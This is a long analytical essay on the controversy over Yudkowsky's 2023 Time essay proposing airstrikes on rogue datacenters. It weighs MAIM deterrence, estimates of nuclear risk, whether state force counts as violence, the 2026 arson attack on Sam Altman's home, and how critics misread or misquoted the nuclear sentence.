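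Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the critics' objections are really to the race to superintelligence. They argue that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt rivals to strike early whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM, and that clear warnings, gradual steps and inspections would make this less likely. They may be too optimistic about the gradual steps, since governments that prepare to strike each other's datacenters may become readier to do it. But they are right that some nuclear risk exists even if nobody threatens anyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could help an attacker find missiles and submarines and shorten the time leaders have to decide. A fair estimate of *q*, the extra nuclear risk from a policy of strikes, has to subtract whatever nuclear risk a successful halt would prevent.

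MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) opens with Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes and criticises MAIM from his side of the debate. It argues that once AIs are doing the research, outsiders may have too little time to notice and respond. Sabotage would probably only delay the project, and a country that expects to dominate the world won't give up over a delay. Its rivals would then have to threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, which makes a wider war more likely. MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, at something outsiders can see, such as a chip factory or a large concentration of chips.

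Yudkowsky drew the line in roughly the same place in 2023. A data center takes months to build and uses a lot of electricity, so the alliance would have time to find it and negotiate. But the alliance would also be threatening a country that hadn't yet trained a dangerous AI and might never do so.

### How large the risk is

Forecasters have very little evidence on this question. titotal gave the United States less than a 1% chance of yielding to a Chinese ultimatum. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives about a 60% chance that the United States would back down under MAIM. The two estimates are for slightly different scenarios, because Delaney assumes that Chinese attacks, perhaps only cyberattacks, have already set American AI back by at least six months. Even so, careful people who agree about most of the facts should not differ this much if the evidence were good.

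The risk of nuclear war from threatening a holdout is the chance that it defies the threat, times the chance that the alliance then strikes, times the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war. Suppose the holdout has a 50% chance of giving in, the alliance always carries out its threat, and a strike has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. The risk is then 5%. If titotal is right that the holdout would almost never give in, the risk is nearly 10%.

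The risk also grows with repetition. If each raid has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, ten raids together have a 40% chance. Governments that bomb a programme once often bomb it again. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and were at war with Iran again eight months later.

A risk of between 1% and 20% would fit the record of past attacks for a single raid on an isolated datacenter in North Korea, made after a long warning and with China's agreement. Yudkowsky's phrase "some risk" describes that fairly. A campaign against Russia or China would hit many sites in a country with hundreds or thousands of warheads, after its leaders had promised to use them. No past attack resembles this, and Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis is probably a better guide to it than India's raids on Pakistan.

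## Whether proposing state force is a call for violence

The airstrike Yudkowsky proposed is enough by itself to support the charge that he called for violence, even if he is right that he never asked anyone to fire a nuclear weapon. Achiam made that charge on the day Time published the essay, and it resurfaced in 2026 after someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive.

### The case that an airstrike is violence

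Technicians and guards work in datacenters. A missile that hits a datacenter during a shift kills them, just as a terrorist's truck bomb would, even if a president ordered the strike under a treaty. Proposing the strike means proposing to kill people in certain circumstances.

A German commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay made this case well, saying they couldn't understand people who stop recognising violence once someone in authority uses it legally. The commenter argued that a police officer who shoots someone may be acting legally, and even morally, but the shooting is still violent. If legality changed that, the American bombing of Vietnam would count as non-violent. The commenter, who had also spent time in Iran and South Africa, gave this background as a reason for finding little comfort in legality.

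The commenter would not bomb a datacenter even with a government's approval, and so would not ask a government to do it. But the commenter was "highly sympathetic" to Yudkowsky's bluntness, because anyone who wants such a treaty to work has to support violent enforcement if diplomacy fails. Another reader objected that nobody was failing to recognise the violence, since Yudkowsky had gone out of his way to acknowledge it. Yudkowsky did write about airstrikes and a shooting war in a magazine for general readers, but some of his defenders recognised the violence less clearly when they insisted that he had only asked for a treaty.

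Critics in the technology industry were less sympathetic. Solana wrote that Yudkowsky had moved the debate "in the direction of violence". In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compares sincere believers in killer AI to the Baptists who campaigned for Prohibition in the United States. He says that their demands range from a ban on AI development up to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and that their reasoning may require a great deal of violence and death. He says he would not normally question their motives, but does so because their position is "already calling for physical violence".

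He then calls the movement an apocalypse cult and warns that cults have trouble stopping short of violence. He inserts his own examples into an encyclopedia's definition of such movements, including "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI", which Yudkowsky had publicly ruled out more than two months earlier.

Andreessen treats the violence of the remedy as a mark against the belief, but a remedy's severity is not evidence about whether the danger is real. He separately argues that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If he is right, bombing a datacenter would be senseless killing, but that conclusion depends entirely on his claim about AI. His worry about cults is more serious, because it concerns what frightened followers might do whether or not their leaders approve.

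### The March 30 addendum

Yudkowsky had explained what he meant by "violence" before he wrote the essay. On 10 February 2023 he complained on Twitter that people were fabricating a story that AI alignment theorists advocate violence. When readers pointed out that he favoured regulation, he replied that he meant individuals initiating force. He said he still wanted police officers to exist, would support police action or even military force to close laboratories working on superpathogens, and would wholeheartedly back a treaty against large training runs.

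He developed it in the March 30 addendum, which begins with two political writers, George Orwell on the left and Robert Heinlein on the right. He says they taught him to acknowledge that politics rests on force. Orwell thought totalitarians used vague euphemisms for mass graves to win support for brutal policies without having to justify the harm. Heinlein thought it was beneath a citizen's dignity to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carry guns on the citizen's behalf.

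Yudkowsky then applies this to his own proposal. A law means that some people who defy it go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He says he sees little moral difference between threatening such things and doing them, so he gives up the easy defence that the alliance would probably never have to carry out its threat.

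Yudkowsky thought that people who called this a call for violence were punishing him for being honest about the force the treaty might require. He accepted that they could argue the treaty wasn't worth it. He also thought lawful and unlawful force differ, even though lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force is sometimes right. He held that people usually have this difference in mind when they talk about violence. For example, someone who says "I don't endorse violence" isn't asking to abolish taxes. Yudkowsky dislikes zoning laws that block new housing, but he doesn't endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them, and he thinks a gunman who said the councillor had been violent first would be misusing language.

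The Future of Life Institute's open letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium on laboratories that wouldn't pause, and a government that does this has to be ready to send the police. Hardly anyone called the letter violent, because it didn't mention police. If people are blamed only when they describe the enforcement, others will learn to leave it out, and the public will have a harder time judging what harm a policy might do.

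He is less convincing about ordinary usage. People use the word "violence" for wars, including wars that a parliament has voted for, and an airstrike on another country is much closer to a war than to a zoning law. The tax collector uses force at the end of a long process, against the person who refused to pay, and usually without killing anyone, whereas a missile kills whoever is in the building, with no trial. "He called for violence" is misleading if it makes people imagine a mob or an assassin, which is what Achiam was afraid of, but it's fair if it means that Yudkowsky wanted governments to be ready to kill people to enforce a ban.

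### A country that never accepted the law

The word "lawful" is hardest to defend in the proposal's most dangerous case, the use of force against a country that didn't sign the agreement. Yudkowsky had conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories.

Lack of consent doesn't settle the matter by itself, since people also have to obey tax codes and other laws they never agreed to. But they can usually go to court, and in a democracy they can vote to change the law. A non-signatory can do neither, and the alliance that writes the rule also judges the evidence and carries out the strike.

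Under existing international law, the UN Security Council can authorise force against a country whether or not it has joined a particular treaty, and a strike with that authority would be lawful in the normal sense. Russia, the target in Yudkowsky's 2023 example, could veto that authorisation. The Council could authorise a strike on North Korea, his example in 2026, if Russia at least abstained.

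By 2026 Yudkowsky was relying less on the word "lawful" and more on whether people can predict the force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens with a quip by the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, that the government collects all taxes by holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky read it as a child and concluded that government is violence. He now distinguishes violence that people can predict from violence that they can't. In a well-run state, force comes from a short list of sources whose rules anyone can learn, so people can avoid being shot by paying their taxes. He admits that the rules may still be terrible, as when a peasant has to hand over two thirds of the harvest. But he thinks people living under bad laws are better off if they can avoid the violence by obeying.

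That the strike is predictable and avoidable is a better answer to the problem of the non-signatory, because a country doesn't have to accept a rule to know what will happen if it breaks it. If the alliance has given a clear warning, the country can avoid the strike by not building the datacenter. But this answer also proves less, because the violence of a gang that charges every shop the same protection money is predictable too, and shops can avoid it by paying. And although the head of government can avoid the strike, a technician on the night shift can't, least of all in North Korea, where workers aren't free to quit.

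### The attack on Sam Altman's house

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Authorities say the same man was at OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later, hitting the glass doors with a chair and telling security guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) identifies the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston. Police say they found kerosene, a lighter and a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" by AI and urged others to kill. According to the federal complaint, he wrote that he planned to kill Altman and appeared to list other AI chief executives (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

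Federal prosecutors charged him with explosives and firearms offences. San Francisco's district attorney added a charge of attempted murder, as Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported. He pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

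Moreno-Gama knew Yudkowsky's arguments. Journalists at Longview Investigations had interviewed him in January, after noticing that he had asked on an activist group's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. He told them that he had really been drawn in by the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. In the recording, published as The Last Invention's *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), he guesses that the first video he saw on the subject was one of Yudkowsky's. He doesn't mention the Time essay or airstrikes. When the interviewer asks what should happen, he suggests regulation and a cap on building data centers.

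Lozano and Oyekanmi's account of the complaint doesn't mention the essay either. The FBI had not finished investigating a Substack account in his name when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the case, so investigators may have learned more since. On this evidence, he had adopted Yudkowsky's view of the danger, but nothing shows that he had read the passage.

### The incitement charge

One critic, the technology investor Garry Tan, connected Moreno-Gama to the essay anyway. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Tan calls the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology. He quotes Yudkowsky's line in Time about everyone on Earth dying, and says that Yudkowsky called for airstrikes on data centers and preferred the risk of a nuclear exchange to a completed training run. He notes that Moreno-Gama had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book four months before the attack. He brings up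 the airstrikes again and, a few lines later, writes that a 20-year-old "took those words at face value".

Tan gives no evidence that Moreno-Gama had read those words in Time. Taken at face value, they would have led him to support a treaty, because Yudkowsky wrote about governments enforcing a worldwide halt, and throwing a bottle of petrol at a private house does not enforce one. Under American law, speech counts as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and an essay that asks governments to negotiate falls far short of that standard.

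Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports a more careful version of the charge from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She said that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action", even if nobody explicitly calls for violence. This could well be true of Moreno-Gama, given what he said in January. But it has little to do with state force, because if the prediction that everyone will die is what drives people to violence, leaving the airstrike out of the Time essay would have made no difference.

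Her argument also applies to any frightening warning, including a correct one. Yudkowsky replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that leaders should ask their followers to behave, and that the leaders of his movement do, but that this can't be expected to work every time because some people are mentally ill. If everyone had to stop discussing a danger because an unstable person might react badly, he argues, that person would decide what everyone else may talk about. The activist groups had tried to discourage violence. Stop AI, which protests outside AI companies, says Moreno-Gama asked whether he would be banned over violence, and that he stopped posting after it answered with a firm yes. PauseAI, a separate group that campaigns for a halt, says none of his 34 messages on its forum explicitly called for violence.

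Critics can object without demanding silence, though. Altman wrote after the attack that fear about AI "is justified", and asked people to tone down their rhetoric. The Dossier granted that the movement's leaders had condemned the violence, but asked what followers should conclude once petitions and policy work have failed. The question is awkward for Yudkowsky because he had told readers that only governments could save their lives, and soon afterwards that he didn't expect governments to do it.

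### Why he thinks individual violence can't work

Yudkowsky answers that attacks by individuals would not stop AI, however desperate the attackers were. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided that the work was too dangerous and tried to close the laboratory, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips that company would have bought. No researcher holds a secret that the rest couldn't find a few months later. He says that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

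He compares a violent activist to a parent who kills puppies because a child has terminal cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One commenter thought the comparison too easy, since the person who threw the bottle presumably thought Altman was helping to cause the disease. The commenter suggested a parent who kills smokers instead. That comparison is closer, but killing smokers wouldn't cure the child either.

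This also explains how Yudkowsky can support an airstrike on a datacenter and oppose a truck bomb at the same kind of building. The alliance would be destroying the one site that threatened a ban that was working everywhere else, while the bomber would leave all the other sites running.

The argument is weakest on whether delay would help. Another commenter argued that slowing down a leading laboratory might gain months to pass global laws or make progress on safety. The commenter meant local campaigns and bans, but an attacker could reason the same way. Someone replied that political violence makes it harder to build the coalition that a global law needs. Yudkowsky claims that statistics support this, because movements with nonviolent doctrines succeed more often, at least in countries with functioning police. A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80% confident that violent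 protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but had found no decent evidence on the case most relevant here, a mostly peaceful movement with a few violent members.

Asked in the January interview whether someone should kill Altman, Moreno-Gama said no, because one person wouldn't make "that much of a dent", and added that it wasn't practical. He already knew a version of Yudkowsky's argument, and if the charges are true, it held him back for less than three months. The document police found on him suggests he changed his mind because he hoped others would follow his example, so he no longer expected the effect to be limited to what one person could do.

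Tan objects to the way Yudkowsky argues against violence. When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he didn't attack datacenters, he replied by asking whether anyone who read that he had done so would conclude that AI had been stopped. Tan observes that this is not the same as saying that violence is wrong, and concludes that Yudkowsky's restraint is "strategic, not moral". Yudkowsky says he argues this way because only some people would believe him if he said his side had morals, while the argument that violence wouldn't work should convince anyone. According to a commenter, when people on Twitter took him to mean that terrorism would be fine if it worked, he denied it and linked to his old essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, where he had argued that people are so good at talking themselves into harmful acts for a good cause that they should keep to certain rules even when breaking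 them seems right. So Tan is wrong about Yudkowsky's views. But the same commenter noticed that a long argument about whether terrorism works makes ordinary people nervous, because they expect to hear that it's evil.

### States that break their own rules

The best objection was in the first comment under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. The commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but saw no argument for treating state force as the former and all other force as the latter. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, the commenter wrote, its force was legitimate because it kept to norms that the king was violating, not because it had been part of the state. States can also be capricious, and can crush the institutions that would hold them to account. The commenter expected people with no other recourse to act in self-defence, and did not even hope that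 sane people would refrain from acting against those who "seem to be trying to kill everyone".

A reader in Russia, who did not mean to attack the essay, found the idea of avoidable state violence strangely unintuitive. A day later, the reader realised that this came from living in a country where the authorities write laws so broadly that everyone breaks them. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state", but the alliance he proposed would include China and, if all went well, Russia.

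This objection weakens the simple version of his distinction, in which a government's force is orderly because a government is using it. It does less damage to the case for the treaty, since a government that is arbitrary at home can still keep a clear commitment abroad. The Soviet Union jailed people for telling jokes, yet it cooperated with the United States against the spread of nuclear weapons. The objection also does little to justify attacking someone with a Molotov cocktail. Parliament raised an army in public and told the king what it wanted before it fought him, whereas Moreno-Gama's document, as The Last Invention reports it, included a message for Altman to read after the fire, asking him to redeem his life if he survived.

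## Which critics accepted the clarifications, and whom they blamed

On 31 March 2023, Yudkowsky said on Twitter that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. Some critics then dropped the claim that he had called for nuclear strikes. Others replied that bombing a nuclear power was bad enough even with conventional weapons, and a few kept repeating the claim. People also argued about who was to blame for the confusion, and some of Yudkowsky's defenders thought he was partly at fault.

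### Critics who read the passage again

The clearest retraction came from a LessWrong user called Noosphere89, in the comments on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*. In that post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) asked for more empathy and less vilification of OpenAI. One commenter described when they had begun to lose faith in Yudkowsky, and Noosphere89 replied that for him it was the Time article "and his calls for nuclear strikes on AI centers".

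Another user told Noosphere89 that Yudkowsky had called for no such thing, and asked him to stop lying. Noosphere89 reread the essay, found airstrikes and acts of war but no nuclear strikes, and edited his comment to say that he had misremembered. (The original wording survives because the reply quoted it.) He called this "sort of" a retraction, but he still thought that Yudkowsky was overconfident, that the essay would mislead the public, and that Yudkowsky couldn't discuss AI without polarising people. He also thought Yudkowsky was coming dangerously close to hoping for warfare. That last claim is still too strong, since Yudkowsky had called the strike a horrible last resort and wanted it never to happen.

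A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where jacquesthibs had posted extracts from the essay, accused Yudkowsky of "nuclear blackmail" and compared his plan to China giving the United States three months to disband OpenAI or be nuked. When someone objected that he was proposing an international treaty, not American threats of a first strike, the commenter quoted the passage and insisted that only one interpretation was possible. Later in the same comment, after rereading the passage, they wrote that he more likely meant a threat to bomb datacenters with conventional weapons, though they still called this brinkmanship. The objector replied that someone who realises they were wrong while writing a comment can just say so.

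In both cases somebody had contradicted the critic, but rereading the passage was what convinced the critic. This is good evidence that the passage, read carefully, doesn't call for a nuclear strike. It also shows that people who follow the subject closely can read or remember it as calling for one.

### Two proposed notes on one tweet

On 2 April 2023 two Community Notes participants disagreed about whether a tweet about the essay needed correcting. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) preserves the earlier proposal, whose author wrote that Yudkowsky calls for treaties to stop rogue states from developing advanced AI "but does not call for nuclear strikes". The author marked the tweet as containing a factual error and lacking important context.

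The archive gives the tweet's number, 1642244408421625856, but not its author or text. Twitter encodes the posting time in these numbers, and this tweet was posted at about 19:16 UTC on 1 April, after Yudkowsky had explained himself. It presumably accused him of wanting nuclear strikes, because otherwise the note would have had nothing to correct. The note's author also describes the essay as being about "AI research by LeCun and Facebook", which is odd because the essay argues against every large training run in the world. The most likely explanation is that the tweet had something to do with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent company, but that is a guess.

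The other proposal came fourteen hours later, from the participant who argued that a strike would probably provoke a nuclear war anyway. According to Birdwatch Archive, the participant marked the tweet as not misleading because it expressed a personal opinion, and ended the proposal with "Note not needed".

Twitter shows a note to ordinary users only after enough raters, including people who usually disagree with each other, have found it helpful. On 3 April both proposed notes had the status "needs more ratings", and the archive lists only four ratings for the earlier one and one for the other. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) shows that somebody rated the correction unhelpful about an hour after it was posted. On this record, ordinary users who saw the tweet never saw a correction beneath it.

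The second writer conceded that Yudkowsky had written "airstrike" and not "nuke", but the two disagreed about whether the difference was worth pointing out. The difference matters if the tweet claimed that he had called for nuclear strikes. The accuracy of that claim depends on what he wrote, not on what the policy might lead to, and a critic who expects an airstrike to start a nuclear war can say so.

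### "A weird thing to get hung up on"

Another reader of the thread, iceman, was more upset by the user who corrected Noosphere89 than by the false claim. iceman agreed that Yudkowsky hadn't called for a nuclear first strike, but thought that if an airstrike led to nuclear war, whether the missiles flew in a first strike or in retaliation was "a weird thing to get hung up on". To iceman, insisting on the difference felt like a way of avoiding the real subject, a proposal to attack a country that had never signed anything.

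iceman is right that it makes no difference to the dead. It makes a large difference to how many people are likely to die, though. A nuclear strike makes the use of nuclear weapons certain, while a single conventional raid on North Korea, on the rough estimate given earlier, might carry a risk of between 1% and 20%. A critic who thinks the risk would be close to 100% can fairly say that the distinction hardly matters, but then the critic has to defend that number.

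The user who had made the correction replied more gently. They said that nuclear war frightened them too, and that anyone who doubted the danger from AI had good reason to be scared by the proposal. They still thought a pre-emptive nuclear strike was far more alarming than a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another participant guessed that iceman didn't feel, at gut level, that a rogue cluster was worse than a 20% risk of a full nuclear exchange. They asked iceman whether, if a country were building a weapon that would ignite the atmosphere according to our best physics, it would still be deranged to risk war to stop it once everything else had failed.

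Most people would probably say no, which suggests that much of the horror at Yudkowsky's plan comes from doubt about the danger. But the example relies on "our best physics" and, like the comparison with smallpox, assumes a certainty that nobody has about superintelligent AI. A reader could therefore support stopping the atmosphere bomb but oppose bombing a datacenter.

iceman's objection had a long life. In 2024 a commenter on *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* linked to it with approval. This commenter granted that Yudkowsky had not explicitly called for violence, but protested that "treaties are not usually enforced with nuclear war". Someone answered that he hadn't proposed that either, and pasted in the sentence from Time with the March 31 addendum underneath.

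The thread then turned from nuclear enforcement to whether bombing a nuclear-armed non-signatory would break international norms. One participant cited piracy, which navies suppress by force regardless of whether anyone has signed a treaty. Another accepted the example but knew of no case where anyone had enforced such a principle against a nuclear-armed country. The commenter who had linked to iceman thought this was the central issue. They considered the taboo on nuclear war much stronger than other international norms, and the reason states fight through proxies and covert operations.

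One participant replied that the taboo forbids answering a conventional strike with a nuclear one, not the conventional strike itself, and cited as evidence that Iran had recently fired a huge number of missiles at Israel. This seems to describe the norm correctly. But a government planning a raid needs to know whether the other side will keep to the norm after its datacenter is destroyed, and the norm's existence can't guarantee that.

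### Critics who kept the claim, and critics who didn't need it

Andreessen's June 2023 essay, which refers to "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI", is the clearest case of a prominent critic attributing nuclear strikes to Yudkowsky's side after he had ruled them out. Forum users made vaguer claims. One commenter on *That Alien Message The Animation*, a forum post about a film of one of Yudkowsky's stories, complained that Yudkowsky wanted people to be ready "to cause nuclear war to enforce his priorities". The word "cause" is defensible, since a raid that provoked a nuclear reply would be one cause of the war. But by leaving out the word "risk", the commenter presented a war that Yudkowsky thought might follow as one he was ready to bring about.

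Torres, Tan and the Spectator's reviewer attacked the proposal for risking nuclear war, without making the mistake of saying that the alliance's own airstrike would be nuclear. All three were harsher about Yudkowsky than Noosphere89 was.

### What his defenders conceded

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, defended Yudkowsky at length soon after the essay appeared. He wrote that Yudkowsky never called for any use of nuclear weapons, including first use. He said that anyone who claimed otherwise had misread the essay, was exaggerating on purpose, was lying, or had heard a garbled retelling. He explained the sentence much as Yudkowsky had.

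He also thought it was easy to see how people had garbled a willingness to risk a nuclear exchange and to bomb a rogue datacenter into support for the first use of nuclear weapons. He admitted that he would have written the essay differently, even if he had shared all of Yudkowsky's beliefs. He would have asked for the same international ban but left out the two sentences that everyone was quoting, and accepted a less stark essay. He didn't conclude that Yudkowsky had been wrong to include them, because boldness sometimes works, and a reporter had raised the essay at the White House.

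Mowshowitz was less willing to divide the blame when he returned to the subject in 2024, after noticing that Achiam had called Yudkowsky "Bomb the Datacenters" in a thread about something else. In *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he called such talk "extremely bad and wrong". By Mowshowitz's account, Yudkowsky had said only that if there was an international agreement against developing AGI, you would use force to uphold it once the alternatives ran out. Mowshowitz added that every law and treaty works this way.

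This defence is too generous. In the Time essay, Yudkowsky wrote about a country *outside* the agreement, and he said nothing about exhausting the alternatives first. Nor is every treaty backed by a threat of war. A commenter on the post made this point, and another person had made it more fully in an earlier discussion, listing the usual ways treaties are enforced: diplomatic isolation, conditions on aid, sanctions, frozen assets, a damaged reputation, and the threat that others will stop complying too. That person thought it was bad that the essay had spread the idea that treaties generally rest on threats of war. Like Vice, defenders who describe the proposal as ordinary treaty enforcement misreport the passage, though they make it sound milder rather than worse.

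Mowshowitz also reprinted an argument between Achiam and Ngo, in which Ngo blamed the critics. Ngo told Achiam that if people read proposals for international policy as calls for individual action, then any opinion about international relations amounts to advocating murder. He thought Achiam was spreading the very idea he feared, that people worried about AI approve of violence. Achiam answered that he didn't think he had misunderstood anything. Ngo's warning is sensible, because a frightened person who keeps hearing that the best-known critic of AI endorses violence may come to believe it, and is more likely to get that idea from an angry tweet than from the essay.

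### Did somebody have to tell them?

In the March 31 addendum Yudkowsky had blamed the misreading on people who described the essay to others.

One person who circulated the addendum on LessWrong disagreed with this part of it. They copied the addendum into a discussion because they thought it useful to have the meaning spelled out, but added that some LessWrong users had probably got the wrong impression on their own, by reading quickly. The user who corrected Noosphere89 likewise called the initial misreading understandable.

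Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics can use the order of events to show whether hostile summaries caused the misreading. jacquesthibs posted the passage on the forum at 23:30 UTC on 29 March and had collected the 19 angry tweets within about four hours. Almost everyone who read the essay after the first evening could therefore have seen a hostile summary beforehand.

It helps a little to see how early readers on that forum understood the passage:

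| Reader | What the reader took the passage to propose |
|---|---|
| David Mathers | Pre-emptive military strikes, including on nuclear powers |
| titotal | Risking nuclear war to prevent training runs |
| justsaying | Bombing Chinese datacenters at the risk of nuclear war |
| bruce | Going, perhaps, to "any lengths to stop AI development" |
| Perkins | "Literal nuclear strikes and great power war" |

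Only Wil Perkins wrote in these comments that Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes. He seems to have posted his comment by the middle of 31 March, on a site where anyone could check the exact words. The forum commenter who complained of "nuclear blackmail" also misread the passage at first, as a nuclear threat. The other comments in the table are hostile or uneasy, but they don't mention a nuclear attack by the alliance. This counts a little in Yudkowsky's favour, since it suggests that an unsympathetic reader could dislike the passage without thinking it called for nuclear strikes. But the forum's members knew his views unusually well, and five people who cared enough to comment don't represent a magazine's readers.

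lilly's four friends, who never mention nuclear war in her summary, were closer to ordinary readers. In the thread that jacquesthibs had started, she added that they weren't involved in effective altruism and that she had talked about the risk from AI with only one of them before. Their complaints were about gaps in the argument. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want our atoms, and was reminded of first hearing Descartes' proof that God exists.

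Perkins objected that lilly shouldn't show the essay to outsiders in case it put them off effective altruism. In reply, lilly pointed out that Time had 1.6 million print readers and that the essay never mentioned the movement.

The poll is weak evidence about how readers understood the nuclear sentence. lilly wanted to know whether the essay would alienate people, and she didn't ask her friends what they thought Yudkowsky wanted governments to do, so a friend who had misread the sentence might not have mentioned it. Even if every misreader would have, four people are too few to rule out a common misreading. If a quarter of all readers misread the sentence, there would still be a 32% chance that none of these four did. If half of all readers misread it, the chance would be about 6%. The poll therefore makes it unlikely that most readers misread the sentence, but the misreading could still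 have been common enough to produce a large number of posts on Twitter.

### The wording and the one-day deadline

Others blamed the wording. JWS, who was broadly sympathetic to Yudkowsky, called the pushback "predictable" in jacquesthibs's thread, but wondered whether it might be worth accepting in order to say aloud what nobody else would. The economist Tyler Cowen went further and, according to Mowshowitz, took Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent.

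The most detailed criticism of this kind appeared in the replies to Ngo's *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*. One commenter had argued that Yudkowsky could have avoided the confusion only by adding a small lecture on international relations to the essay. The commenter who had objected to "run some risk" replied that there were much easier remedies. This critic thought that most smart people would have picked the sentences about nuclear exchange if they had spent five minutes asking which ones would do the most damage if misunderstood. The critic granted that we can't see all the places where Yudkowsky did edit sensibly, but called the confusion "avoidable if actually trying".

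Yudkowsky's remark in 2026 that Time had given him one day to write the essay is the closest thing to an answer. A day is short for an article proposing such sweeping changes, and the deadline probably explains some of the gaps, such as the missing steps between the intelligence report and the strike. It doesn't explain the nuclear sentence as well, because he could have clarified that in a few minutes. Writing "conventional airstrike" would have added one word, and "even if that country has nuclear weapons" seven more.

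Yudkowsky also knew that people were watching for this sort of thing, as his February 2023 complaint on Twitter shows. He weakened the excuse himself in 2026 by saying that he had worded the airstrike sentence carefully. He may have taken less care over the sentence that followed, but in that case a reader who had trouble with it wasn't necessarily influenced by anyone else.

Many writers fail to guess which of their sentences will become famous, and hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Still, a sentence that ranks something above preventing a full nuclear exchange is a strong candidate in any essay.

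### What readers left out

The commenter who had mentioned the small lecture was defending Yudkowsky, and blamed a limit on how much people can keep in mind. The commenter argued that many people who are told X would imply Y will lose track of the connection and conclude that the speaker asserted both X and Y. According to the commenter, this happens because they can't hold two statements and the relation between them in their heads without slowing down or drawing a diagram, not because their culture interprets such sentences differently. The commenter believed this was how the nuclear sentence turned into a crazier one. An explanation would have helped in this case, the commenter thought, but a habit of simplifying everything into short sentences would be catastrophic, because nobody can solve the alignment problem that way.

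Yudkowsky's critic in that exchange replied that researchers can do the difficult thinking somewhere quieter and give the public a simple summary. That is surely right about Time. Alignment research doesn't take place in its opinion pages, so a clearer sentence there would not have hindered it.

The theory about lost conditions only partly explains the nuclear misreading. A reader who drops the "if" from the nuclear sentence is left with allied nuclear countries "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange", which is alarming but isn't a call for nuclear strikes. To read it as one, they must also drop the words "run some risk of".

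That explanation fits the airstrike passage much better. Yudkowsky wrote that *if* intelligence indicates that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, governments should be willing to destroy it. Without the condition and the agreement, his proposal becomes "bomb the datacenters", which is close to the title of Solana's article and to Achiam's nickname for Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz complained of the same error, writing that people were confusing a willingness to order an airstrike as a last resort with a demand for one now.

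Another commenter doubted that memory was the problem and suggested that people follow an "if" statement well when they take its premise seriously. On this account, people who are sure the premise is false refuse to imagine it being true because that seems pointless, so they resist whatever is supposed to follow from it. They might not be able to explain that they are doing this.

The commenter's suggestion fits the response to the Time essay rather well. Yudkowsky's airstrike would happen in a world where the great powers have become convinced that large training runs could kill everyone, and have shut down their own. Someone who finds that world absurd will naturally picture the airstrike in the present one, where it would be an unprovoked attack on a company making chatbots. Vice, with its scorn for "stochastic parrots", is an obvious example. lilly's friends may be an example of the opposite.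 They weren't sure why an AI would kill anyone, but they were willing to suppose that the experts might be right, and in lilly's summary none of them remarked on the bombing. Four people are very little evidence, but their reaction is what one would expect if the commenter is right.

The suggestion also puts some of the blame back on Yudkowsky, which his defender's theory doesn't. A better-constructed sentence might have been enough if readers had merely been unable to keep everything in mind. But if they couldn't take the premise seriously, he had to persuade them of the danger before telling them what he would risk to prevent it, all in about two thousand words.

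### Misreading and lying

By 2026 Yudkowsky had a less forgiving explanation. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he wrote that his phrasing was clear even out of context, provided people quoted it accurately. He said that some self-described accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, had "just lied" about it, though not all of them had. When challenged, they would answer that he had pretty much said what they claimed and that there was no important difference. His stock reply was that if the difference was worth lying about, it must be important.

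The line is a good reply to anyone who knows the real wording and prefers the false one, but it doesn't show that a misquotation is a lie. Noosphere89 had nothing to gain from a false quotation. He misremembered the essay two months after reading it, on a forum whose copy included Yudkowsky's denial, and he corrected himself when he checked. The user who told him to stop lying was right about what the essay said but mistook his error for a lie.

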